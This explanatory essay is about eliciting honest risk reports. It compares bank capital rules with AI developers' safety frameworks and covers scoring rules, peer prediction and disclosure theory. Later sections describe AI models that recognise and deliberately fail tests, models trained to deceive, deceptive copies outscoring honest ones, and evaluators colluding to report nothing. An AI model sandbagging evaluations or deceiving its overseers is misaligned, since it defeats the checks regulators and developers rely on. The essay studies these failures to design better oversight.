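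In the 1990s Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a commitment contract called *precommitment* for this problem. The Federal Reserve Board sought public comment on the idea in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would choose how much capital to set aside for trading losses over a period such as the next three or six months. If it lost more than that, the regulator would fine it, raise its capital requirement or restrict its trading. The regulator would not have to estimate how much the bank might lose.

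The bank's decision is another version of the newsvendor problem. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents a quarter, and the fine is $2 for each dollar of loss above the commitment. The bank should raise its commitment until the chance of a larger loss falls to 0.02/2, or 1%. If its quarterly results are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $100 million, it will commit $233 million. A bank with twice the standard deviation would commit twice as much, so the commitment would reveal the bank's risk.

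But a bank whose capital cost 4 cents a quarter would accept a 2% chance of a fine and commit only $205 million. The regulator could not tell it from a safer bank with a standard deviation of $88 million and a capital cost of 2 cents. Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, argues in *Commentary* that the right penalty differs between banks because it depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators cannot observe. Parkinson adds that Kupiec and O'Brien had come to the same view. A menu of capital requirements and penalties would not solve the problem, because the regulator would need the same information to design it.

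Limited liability was another objection. Penalties deter a bank that expects to stay in business, but a bank close to insolvency may not care about a fine it will never pay. The Federal Reserve asked whether it should therefore allow only well-capitalised banks to take part. It also recognised the receiver's commitment problem, since banks had to be reasonably certain that the regulator would impose the penalties, yet the Federal Reserve wanted to be able to suspend them after extreme price movements caused by economy-wide instability.

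Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, point out that a bank's traders and managers decide how much risk to take, but its shareholders bear the losses and pay the fine. Shareholders could correct this through pay if managers cared only about money. But some managers may also want to become stars by making a huge profit, and controlling them tightly would reduce the shareholders' profit. They propose that a bank that breaks its commitment should spend a fixed period under strict limits on risk. Managers who enjoy taking risks would then have a reason to keep the commitment, provided they expected to stay at the bank.

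Parkinson doubts that strict rules avoid the problem, since staff can hide their trades, as happened at Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. But Parkinson likes the idea of a probation period and suggests that banks could hold less capital than the standard rules require, subject to a minimum, until their losses exceed the amount they chose.

Ten large banks tried precommitment from October 1996 to September 1997. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reports that no bank lost more than it had committed, and that the banks concluded the approach was a viable alternative to the existing rules. But all ten made a trading profit in every quarter, so, as Parkinson notes, they would have kept their commitments even if they had committed no capital. The banks generally chose much less capital than the existing rules would have required. They also assumed for the trial that the only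 penalty for a breach would be having to disclose it. In 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, was not actively considering precommitment.

### What banks did when they reported their own risk

The Basel Committee had instead chosen, in 1996, to let banks use their own risk models and to check the results afterwards. Each bank calculates its *value at risk*, the loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its capital requirement is this figure, scaled up from one day to ten, times a multiplier. Regulators count the *exceptions*, the days on which the bank lost more than its value at risk, and raise the multiplier if there are too many. The committee's 2019 standard keeps the same three zones:

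| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the 2019 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 1.7 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 2 |

(The newer multipliers are smaller because they apply to a different measure, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of market stress.)

This review strategy has about 250 observations a year, far more than an AI developer could supply, and it is still fairly weak. An honest bank should average 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, it has an 11% chance of having five or more and leaving the green zone by chance. A bank whose losses exceed its reported figure twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

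The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the multiplier applies to the bank's own estimate of its risk. Under the 1996 rules, a bank that understated its risk by 25% and received the top multiplier of 4 would need the same capital as an equally risky honest bank with the lowest multiplier of 3 (0.75 × 4 = 3). The same is true under the 2019 standard, where the top multiplier is also a third higher than the lowest. Closer supervision is therefore a stronger deterrent to dishonest banks than the multiplier.

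*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks understate risk when they most need to save capital. It used 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that reports its risk accurately should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. These banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, with 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis in 2007–2009, and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

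A crisis can cause exceptions even at an honest bank, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity, the shareholders' stake, fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. If the bank reported its risk accurately, the number of exceptions should not change, even if having less equity led it to take more or less risk. The effect was stronger when the bank's shares had done badly, which makes raising new capital harder, and when the financial system was under stress.

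One innocent explanation is that the banks that lost the most capital in the crisis also had the worst risk models. To test this, the researchers compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while one just above it already faces much of the yellow zone's penalty. The banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter. This supports the view that incentives mattered, but with only 16 banks, the comparison may rest on few cases. A bank with five recent exceptions may also have a worse model than one with four.

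Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had a better comparison. In 2007 Germany began to let large banks calculate the capital they needed for loans using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default. Regulators approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. As a result, two banks lending to the same firm could both estimate its chance of default in the same year, but only one bank's estimate would affect its capital requirement.

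The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. If the rules had used actual default rates, banks using their own estimates would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital in total, or 76% more. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

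The understatement was greater for loans made after the reform. When a loan already on a bank's books moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered existing figures. Behn and colleagues therefore think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate. Similarly, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk.

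Most of the differences between banks and AI developers make the regulator's job harder in AI. Bank regulators approve risk models before banks use them, and loans default often enough to show which estimates were too low. An AI developer has more freedom in how it estimates the chance of a catastrophe, and it may never see an outcome that contradicts the estimate.

If AI developers behave like these banks, their risk reports will be least reliable when the developers most need permission to release a model, for example because they are short of money or falling behind a rival. A regulator could examine reports more closely at such times. It could also look for an equivalent of the interest rates, a decision in which the developer relies on its own honest estimate. If a company tells the regulator that a model is unlikely to attack computer systems but does not give the model access to its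 own, the regulator should ask why.

### Pledges that developers can rewrite

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. A developer can change these commitments unless a law or contract makes them binding.

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI had made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would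 announce the decision publicly.

The argument about rivals may well be correct, but competition was already a reason to doubt these promises when the companies made them. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it. The deposit in the earlier examples avoids this problem because the developer hands over the money before it knows whether harm will occur.

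Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one from February 2026, which was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of getting past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of outside participants in Anthropic's *bug bounty*, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal on October 6, 2026. The page keeps the original wording of completed or substantially changed goals so that readers can compare promises with results, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

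The roadmap goes beyond safeguards for individual models. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans a policy on how fast AI development should proceed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up.

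The pause is some evidence that a company may hold back even after weakening its promise to do so. Giving up sales is expensive, so the pause makes the company's stated concern more credible than words alone would. How much the company gives up is less clear, because a pause in general release need not stop it from training new models or using them itself. The company could also gain if the pause helped bring about rules that restrain its rivals.

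Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps and also proposes principles for legislation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands, some at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong safety culture. Mowshowitz still considers that culture inadequate, and argues that a company can be the best available and fall short of what the situation requires.

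Developers could make such frameworks firmer by borrowing a rule from precommitment, under which a bank could have changed its capital commitment only at the end of each period, after the regulator had compared it with the bank's losses. A developer could similarly promise that any weakening of its framework would take effect only after six months, or would apply only to models it had not yet begun to train. The developer could still weaken its framework, but not in time to release the model that prompted the change. Someone else, such as a regulator or a major customer with a contract, would need the power to enforce the waiting period, or the developer could drop that too.

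## Paying for accurate risk estimates

A deposit shows whether a developer believes its risk is below some level, but not what it believes the risk to be. To learn that, a regulator can ask for a probability and later charge the developer according to how far it was from what happened. A single outcome cannot prove the estimate wrong, but the developer has to report before it knows the outcome, and under the right formula it expects to pay least by reporting the probability it believes.

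### Two formulas that reward the true probability

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected payoff by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report would lower that payoff. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) lists two common examples, the *quadratic* (or *Brier*) rule and the *logarithmic* rule.

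Under the quadratic rule, a developer that reports a probability *r* pays *k*(*x* − *r*)², where *x* is 1 if there is an accident and 0 if there is not, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. If the developer believes the true probability is *p*, its expected penalty divided by *k* is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The developer therefore pays least on average if it reports the truth.

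Suppose *k* is $1 million and the true risk of an accident in a given year is 10%. A developer that honestly reports 10% expects to pay $90,000, while one that reports 1% expects to pay $98,100, so lying costs $8,100 a year on average. But in the nine years out of ten without an accident, the liar pays only $100 and the honest developer pays $10,000. The liar pays more only in a year with an accident, when it owes $980,100 instead of $810,000.

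The logarithmic rule charges −*K* ln *r* if there is an accident and −*K* ln(1 − *r*) if there is not, where *K* again sets the scale. The expected charge is lowest when *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is true only when *r* equals *p*. This rule is better suited to rare events. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% adds a hundredth as much to the expected charge as reporting 1% instead of 10%, while under the logarithmic rule it adds about a tenth as much. But the logarithmic charge has no upper limit, and a developer that reported a risk of zero would owe an infinite amount after an accident.

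Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about its average payment. A risk-averse forecaster prefers payments that differ less between outcomes, and it can get them by moving its report towards 50%. Suppose a rule pays 1 − (*x* − *r*)², and the forecaster values money at its square root. If it believes the risk is 10%, it does best to report about 17%. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the payments so that the value the forecaster puts on them follows a proper rule. In this example, the payer would pay the square of the original amount. To make this correction, the payer would need to know how risk-averse the forecaster is.

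Small changes to a proper scoring rule can also remove the incentive to report truthfully. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that forecasters have a reason to distort their reports if only the one with the best score wins a prize. Suppose several evaluators all believe that a model has a 2% chance of causing an accident. If one reports 1% and the others report 2%, the one who reports 1% will win if there is no accident, which they all believe is 98% likely.

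*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) found a flaw in some platforms, which multiply a forecaster's score by the share of a question's duration in which the forecaster took part. If a question is due to run for 100 days but the event happens after ten, someone who forecast only on those ten days gets full credit for participation. Forecasters therefore gain by starting with a probability that is too high. Forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date were broadly consistent with this incentive. A question about whether an AI model will cause an accident this year would have the same flaw, since only an accident could end it early.

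A scoring rule also gives the developer a reason to investigate. Suppose a developer thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and a test would show which. Without the test, its best report is 5.5%. The test would reduce its expected penalty by *k* × 0.045², or about 0.2% of *k*. If *k* is $1 million, the test saves about $2,000, so the developer would not run an expensive test for this reason alone.

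Lariviere (2002), in *Inducing Forecast Revelation through Restricted Returns*, studies a similar problem in which a retailer can pay to improve its forecast, but the supplier cannot see whether the retailer has done so. The supplier offers a lower price with tighter limits on returning unsold goods, which appeals to a retailer that has made a forecast and is less likely to be left with surplus stock. IBM tried something similar in the 1990s, giving resellers a special allocation of new laptops if they accepted heavy penalties for returns and cancellations.

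### When the reporter gains from a low estimate

Most developers care about more than their forecasting score. Suppose a developer gains *b* for each unit by which it lowers its reported probability, because a lower figure brings lighter oversight. Leaving out the terms that its report cannot change, its expected payoff is

−*br* − *k*(*r* − *p*)²

This is highest when −*b* − 2*k*(*r* − *p*) = 0, so the developer reports

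*r* = *p* − *b*/(2*k*)

It understates the risk by *b*/(2*k*) whatever the true risk is, unless that would take the report below zero. A larger penalty reduces the distortion but never removes it.

Suppose each percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer. A whole unit of probability is 100 points, so *b* is $1 billion. To limit the distortion to one percentage point, *k* must be $1 billion ÷ (2 × 0.01), or $50 billion.

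A developer with a true risk of 2% would then report 1%, because doing so earns it $10 million and raises its expected penalty by only $5 million. If an accident occurred, it would owe $49 billion, which few developers could pay. Even an honest developer would owe $48 billion after an accident, and its expected penalty would be $980 million. It would probably rather not release the model, even though the benefit of understating the risk was only $10 million per percentage point.

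The logarithmic rule is much cheaper for small risks. To get the same developer to report 1%, *K* has to be only about $1 billion. The developer would then owe about $4.6 billion after an accident, and one that reported the true risk would expect to pay about $97 million. These are still large sums for a report that is only half the true figure.

Spreading the penalty over many events would help more. A regulator could ask for the probability of a security breach in each of 1,000 similar deployments, with a *k* of $50 million for each. If the developer distorted every forecast by the same amount, the incentive to be accurate would be as strong as with one penalty of $50 billion, but no single breach would cost more than $50 million. The regulator could also give each developer a rebate equal to the average penalty its rivals paid. The rebate would not weaken the incentive, because it would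 not depend on the developer's own report. Like deposits, these methods suit fairly common harms better than catastrophes.

Real benefits also tend to come all at once, when a report meets a threshold. Suppose a developer may release its model only if it reports a risk of 1% or less, and the release is worth $500 million. With *k* at $50 billion, reporting 1% when the true risk is 11% would raise the developer's expected penalty by $50 billion × 0.1², or $500 million. Any developer with a true risk between 1% and 11% would therefore lie.

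Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes removing the expert's gain from distorting a forecast instead of outweighing it. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case the mayor will rent a banquet hall from a relative of the weather forecaster. The mayor can make honesty the forecaster's best choice by paying according to an ordinary scoring rule, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. Boutilier proves that every truthful rule for such a forecaster has this form.

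The payer has to know what the decision is worth to the forecaster. If a regulator charged the developer $8 million for each point when the true gain was $10 million, the developer's incentive to lie would fall to $2 million a point. The regulator could then hold the distortion to one point with a *k* of $10 billion instead of $50 billion. Boutilier shows that the size of the error in estimating the stake limits how much an expert can gain by lying, and that lying does little harm near the point where the decision changes, because the decision maker is almost indifferent there.

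For a release worth $500 million, however, the regulator would have to charge the developer $500 million for permission. It could instead pay $500 million to every developer it refused, but then companies could profit by building dangerous models. Boutilier advises consulting experts whose stake is small compared with the decision maker's, or whose interests are similar to the decision maker's. An outside evaluator with no shares in the developer would fit that description better than the developer.

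The size of the payments is less of an obstacle with software agents. If a subagent gains one point of reward for each unit by which it lowers its reported chance of failure, a *k* of 50 points keeps the distortion to one percentage point. The engineer spends no money by awarding points, and the subagent cannot go bankrupt. The engineer may also be able to set *b* to zero by giving no credit for a confident report, but may not know how strongly earlier training rewarded overconfidence.

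### Penalties for bad forecasts inside a company

Companies have a similar problem when their salespeople forecast demand, and they can change their employees' pay more easily than a regulator can fine a developer. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017), which extends an article written with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker, describes a large pharmaceutical company under the pseudonym PharmaCo. Its product managers forecast sales three months ahead, and their pay depended partly on revenue but not on accuracy. Over four years, their forecasts for four sample products were on average 16.2% too high.

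In 2010 PharmaCo's business in one European country began to pay product managers partly for the accuracy of their sales forecasts. The accuracy target determined 6% of a bonus that made up 12% of their salary, so less than 1% of their pay depended on it. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.6% for products sold without a prescription, and the share of forecasts that were too high fell from 68.6% to 55.4%. For prescription medicines, accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 72.2%, although a government price cut had disrupted sales in two of the months. The share of forecasts that were too high fell from 58.0% to 52.6%.

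The pilot had no control group, and the company had also issued a policy explaining why forecasts mattered. One team leader thought the target mainly showed that accuracy was important. The money may therefore have mattered less than the attention it drew to accuracy.

Scheele then tested different payment schemes in a laboratory version of the forecast game. Students played a salesperson and a production planner instead of a manufacturer and a supplier. The salesperson earned a bonus for each unit sold and, in most treatments, paid a penalty for each unit of forecast error. The planner lost money by ordering too much or too little. The main experiment had 64 participants, and a follow-up had 32 new ones.

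| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit too high | Penalty per unit too low | Exaggeration predicted for selfish players | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | No prediction | 41 units |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 44 units | 7 units |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 units | 4 units |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 38 units | 1 unit |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 units | −17 units |
| 10 (follow-up) | 12 | 10 | 14 units | 0 units |
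| 10 (follow-up) | 7 | 5 | 29 units | 4 units |
| 10 (follow-up) | 20 | 10 | 0 units | −7 units |

Average demand was 100 units. With a bonus and no penalty, salespeople exaggerated by 41 units, and the planners' average losses were 374. With penalties, these losses were between 267 and 308 in the main experiment.

These penalties grow in proportion to the error, not to its square. If they are the same for high and low forecasts, the bonus still gives a selfish salesperson a reason to exaggerate. A heavier penalty for high forecasts can remove that incentive, and in theory the difference should be 10 when the bonus is 10. In practice this was far too much, and players understated demand. Scheele estimates that they gave a penalty about 3.6 times as much weight as a bonus of the same size, and that they also disliked lying. A difference of only 2 should therefore be enough, and with that difference,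 forecasts in the follow-up were almost unbiased.

According to a University of Cologne summary, the best schemes penalised high forecasts more heavily than low ones. But their advantage over a simpler scheme was small. With equal penalties of 10, forecasts were exaggerated by only 4 units, and the planners had their lowest losses in the main experiment. The main benefit of unequal penalties is that they can make forecasts truthful with less money at stake.

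An AI developer could use such a scheme for its own safety staff, for example by paying them partly for accurate forecasts of how many times outsiders will get past a model's safeguards each month. The scheme would be reversed to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The experiments suggest starting with small penalties, because a scheme designed for purely selfish people could make the staff overstate the danger. The scheme would not stop managers from changing the figures before the company published them. A regulator also cannot assume that a company will react to fines as strongly as a student reacts to penalties.

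### When a forecast prevents the outcome

A risk estimate can be scored only once the outcome is known, but a regulator that receives a high estimate may stop the model's release. Nobody then finds out whether the model would have caused an accident. An outside evaluator who wants to avoid a penalty could therefore always report a high risk.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains the general problem. A decision maker asks an expert to forecast the results of several possible actions but takes only one, so it can check only one of the forecasts against what happens. An ordinary scoring rule then no longer ensures that the expert tells the truth.

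Suppose a regulator must choose between two safeguards. An expert knows that safeguard A has a 20% chance of failing and B a 95% chance. If the expert says so, the regulator chooses A, and the expert's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × *k*, or 0.16*k*. If the expert instead reports that A is certain to fail and honestly forecasts 95% for B, the regulator chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475*k*. The expert therefore gains by steering the regulator to the worse safeguard, because its failure is easier to predict.

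Work on *decision markets*, in which people forecast the results of possible decisions, offers a remedy. The decision maker chooses partly at random, so that every action has some chance of happening, and divides the expert's penalty by the probability of the action it took. If the regulator chooses the better-looking safeguard 95% of the time and the other 5%, it multiplies the penalty by 20 whenever it uses the less likely one. On average, each forecast then counts equally whichever safeguard the expert recommends, so the expert has no reason to influence the choice.

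*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this method sometimes requires the decision maker to take an action that it expects to be worse. That may be acceptable when choosing between two ways of filtering spam. But if AI models might cause a catastrophe, the regulator would have to release some of those that looked most dangerous. If it did so only 1% of the time, it would have to multiply the penalty by 100, which would turn a *k* of $50 billion into $5 trillion.

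*Proxy Forecasting* proposes scoring experts on their forecasts of something that can be observed whether or not the decision maker takes the action. A regulator could ask experts to forecast how often a team of testers will get past a model's safeguards in two weeks, then run the test before deciding on release. The regulator could then always choose the action that looks best. But the score would reward accurate forecasts of the test result, which help only if the test predicts harm outside the laboratory.

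*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* avoids a deliberate lottery in a different setting, where community members advise a lender on who will repay. The lender always chooses the borrowers who seem most likely to repay. The advisers can still have a strict incentive to be honest because they are uncertain whom the lender will choose when they report. A regulator that combined several independent evaluators' estimates might create similar uncertainty, but an evaluator that was sure the regulator would refuse a model could still report anything.

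### When nobody ever sees the outcome

Some forecasts can't be scored because the events are too distant or too rare, so the payer can only compare one reporter's forecast with another's. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards each reporter for how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose two evaluators examine the same AI model separately. Before they start, the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each evaluator has an 80% chance of seeing a warning sign if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. An evaluator who sees a warning should believe there is a 68% chance that the other saw one too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). One who sees no warning should put that chance at 32%.

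The regulator asks each evaluator only whether it saw a warning. It then works out the matching prediction itself and uses the quadratic rule to score that prediction against the other evaluator's answer. An honest evaluator expects a penalty of 0.218*k*. If an evaluator saw a warning but denies it, the regulator uses a prediction of 32% instead of 68%, and the expected penalty rises to 0.347*k*. Each evaluator therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest.

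But the evaluators could also agree to always report that they saw nothing. Each penalty would then be 0.32² × *k*, or 0.102*k*, less than half of what honest evaluators expect to pay. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that, under peer prediction, uninformative reports can be an equilibrium and pay at least as well as truthful ones. AI developers that judged each other's models would have another reason to choose this equilibrium, because they would all benefit from lighter oversight.

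Shared bias can defeat the method even if nobody colludes. If both evaluators use a test that the model can recognise and deliberately fail, both will honestly report no sign of danger, and the regulator will reward them for agreeing. Using evaluators with completely unrelated evidence does not solve this. *Theorist Toolbox* explains that a reporter's observation must help to predict the report used to score them, or giving the same answer every time will score at least as well as answering honestly. In the paper, an AI system for economic research tried to use peer prediction to get honest grades, but its internal reviewer rejected the scheme because it scored each grader against a figure that was independent of the grader's observation.

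The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people both for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a group of safety researchers say that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but on average the group predicted only 20%. Under the usual logarithmic formula, a "yes" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, while a "no" scores -0.13. Honest answers can score better because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects others to underestimate how common that answer is. If the researchers agree that all of them will say "no" and predict that everyone else will too, their predictions will be perfect and the payer will learn nothing.

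Forecasting researchers have tried simpler versions, such as *reciprocal scoring*, which divides forecasters into groups and rewards them for matching another group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,284 online participants that compared reciprocal scoring with an ordinary scoring rule and with no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced more accurate forecasts than no reward. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those under the ordinary rule, but that difference was not statistically significant. Unlike an AI developer, the participants had little to gain from any particular answer.

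A tournament on risks to humanity also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record, the fifth who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. For experts in the relevant fields, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is weak evidence about the actual risk. The people who best understood other views may have been right to be less worried, but people with typical opinions may also find it easier to guess what is typical.

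Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer to a question, then predicts it again after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the log probability the expert gives to the first model's actual answer. The method does not use the correct answer to the question, but the researchers had it and could check the results against it.

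Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which made it less accurate. Further training on peer prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The usual alternative is to have one model judge another's answers directly. Such judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

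An honest model scored higher than a deceptive copy of itself on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers paired. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Estimates of catastrophic risk may be more like the subjects where the method did badly, because they depend on judgement and disputed assumptions.

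The theory behind the method assumes either that all the models start with the same beliefs or that there are many models with varied beliefs. It also covers only one model deceiving at a time. In one test with four copies of a model and an expert of similar size, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones when two or more of the four were deceptive. The method held up better with a much smaller expert, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. An orchestrator that compares subagents running on the same model could easily face a deceptive majority, since copies tend to behave alike.

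## What AI developers report about dangerous capabilities, and who can check it

Peer prediction is meant for reports that nobody can check against the facts, but outsiders can check some of the evidence that AI developers publish, such as test results. This makes lying harder, though developers can still choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

### What developers publish

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card* describing its tests and their results. Many developers also set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which they say they will add safeguards. A risk report draws on such evidence and can also cover models that the company uses but has not released.

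Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's section on *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, makes eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

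Outsiders can check only part of what developers publish:

| What the developer reports | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for a released model | Whether similar tests give similar scores | How hard the developer tried, and what it left out |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Nothing without special access | All of it |
| Safeguards on public products | Whether people can get past them | Whether they also cover other uses of the model |
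| Monitoring inside the company | Nothing without special access | How much misbehaviour it misses |
| A verdict that a model is below a threshold | Whether the published evidence supports it | Whether unpublished evidence contradicts it |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public product. Anthropic disclosed it in its August report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so the February verdict was mistaken but not necessarily dishonest.

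In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Readers comparing such ratings over time need to check that the standard has stayed the same. Between the two reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained how a receiver can learn everything from evidence it cannot demand. The reporter may withhold the evidence but must be unable to fake it.

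Suppose a test grades every AI model's danger as 10, 50 or 90, with each grade equally likely. A developer can publish its grade or stay silent. The regulator then imposes restrictions whose burden on the developer equals the danger the regulator expects.

If equal numbers of developers had danger grades of 10, 50 and 90, and all of them stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 50, for each. A developer with a grade of 10 would therefore publish it, lowering the regulator's estimate by 40 points. The regulator would then work out that the silent developers had grades of 50 or 90, and would assume 70 for each. A developer with a grade of 50 would now publish too, lowering the estimate by 20 points. Only developers with a grade of 90 would still be silent, so the regulator would treat silence as a 90 and they would gain nothing by hiding their grade.

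Unlike with cheap talk, the regulator learns every grade, even without the power to compel disclosure. But this works only if it knows that each developer has a grade and assumes the worst about any that don't disclose it.

Publishing must also do the developer little harm. Suppose the harm is equivalent to 25 points, perhaps because the test results would help a rival. If the regulator expects a grade of 70 from silent developers, a developer with a grade of 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 75. The process can then stop after the first step, and the regulator can't tell a developer with a grade of 50 from one with a grade of 90.

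### When nobody knows whether a test exists

A company that has never tested its model has no results to publish, even if the model is safe. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that this lets companies with bad results withhold them, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or none.

Take 60 developers, of which 30 have tested their models and 30 have not. The regulator cannot tell which is which. Ten of those that tested have a grade of 10, ten have a grade of 50 and ten have a grade of 90. If only the last ten withhold their results, the silent group consists of them and the 30 untested developers, whose models have an average danger of 50. The average for the whole group is

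(30 × 50 + 10 × 90) / 40 = 60

A developer with a grade of 50 still does better to publish, and one with a grade of 90 now saves 30 by staying silent. The saving is smaller when more developers have tested:

| Share of developers that have tested | Danger the regulator expects after silence | What a developer with a 90 saves by hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 39 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 |
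| 100% | 90 | 0 |

The untested developers lose from this too, because the regulator suspects them of hiding something.

This situation rewards developers for testing in secret. When half of all developers have tested, one that tests its model and hides the result only if it shows a danger of 90 faces restrictions of 40 on average, compared with 60 if it never tests. A regulator could respond by requiring developers to publish every result, but then some might prefer not to test. Suppose releasing a model is worth 60, and the regulator blocks the release only if a test has shown a danger of 90. A developer that doesn't test gets 60, while one that tests has a one in three chance of being blocked and so gets 40 on average.

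The regulator could instead forbid the release of any model that has not passed a test. Developers would then have to test, but they would prefer a weak test. Suppose a strong test detects 90% of very dangerous models (those with a danger of 90), a weak one detects 30%, and neither raises false alarms. The developer has a 70% chance of passing the strong test and a 90% chance of passing the weak one. A model that has passed the strong test has about a 5% chance of being very dangerous, compared with 26% after the weak test. The regulator can allow for this difference only if it knows how strong the test was, as well as that the model passed.

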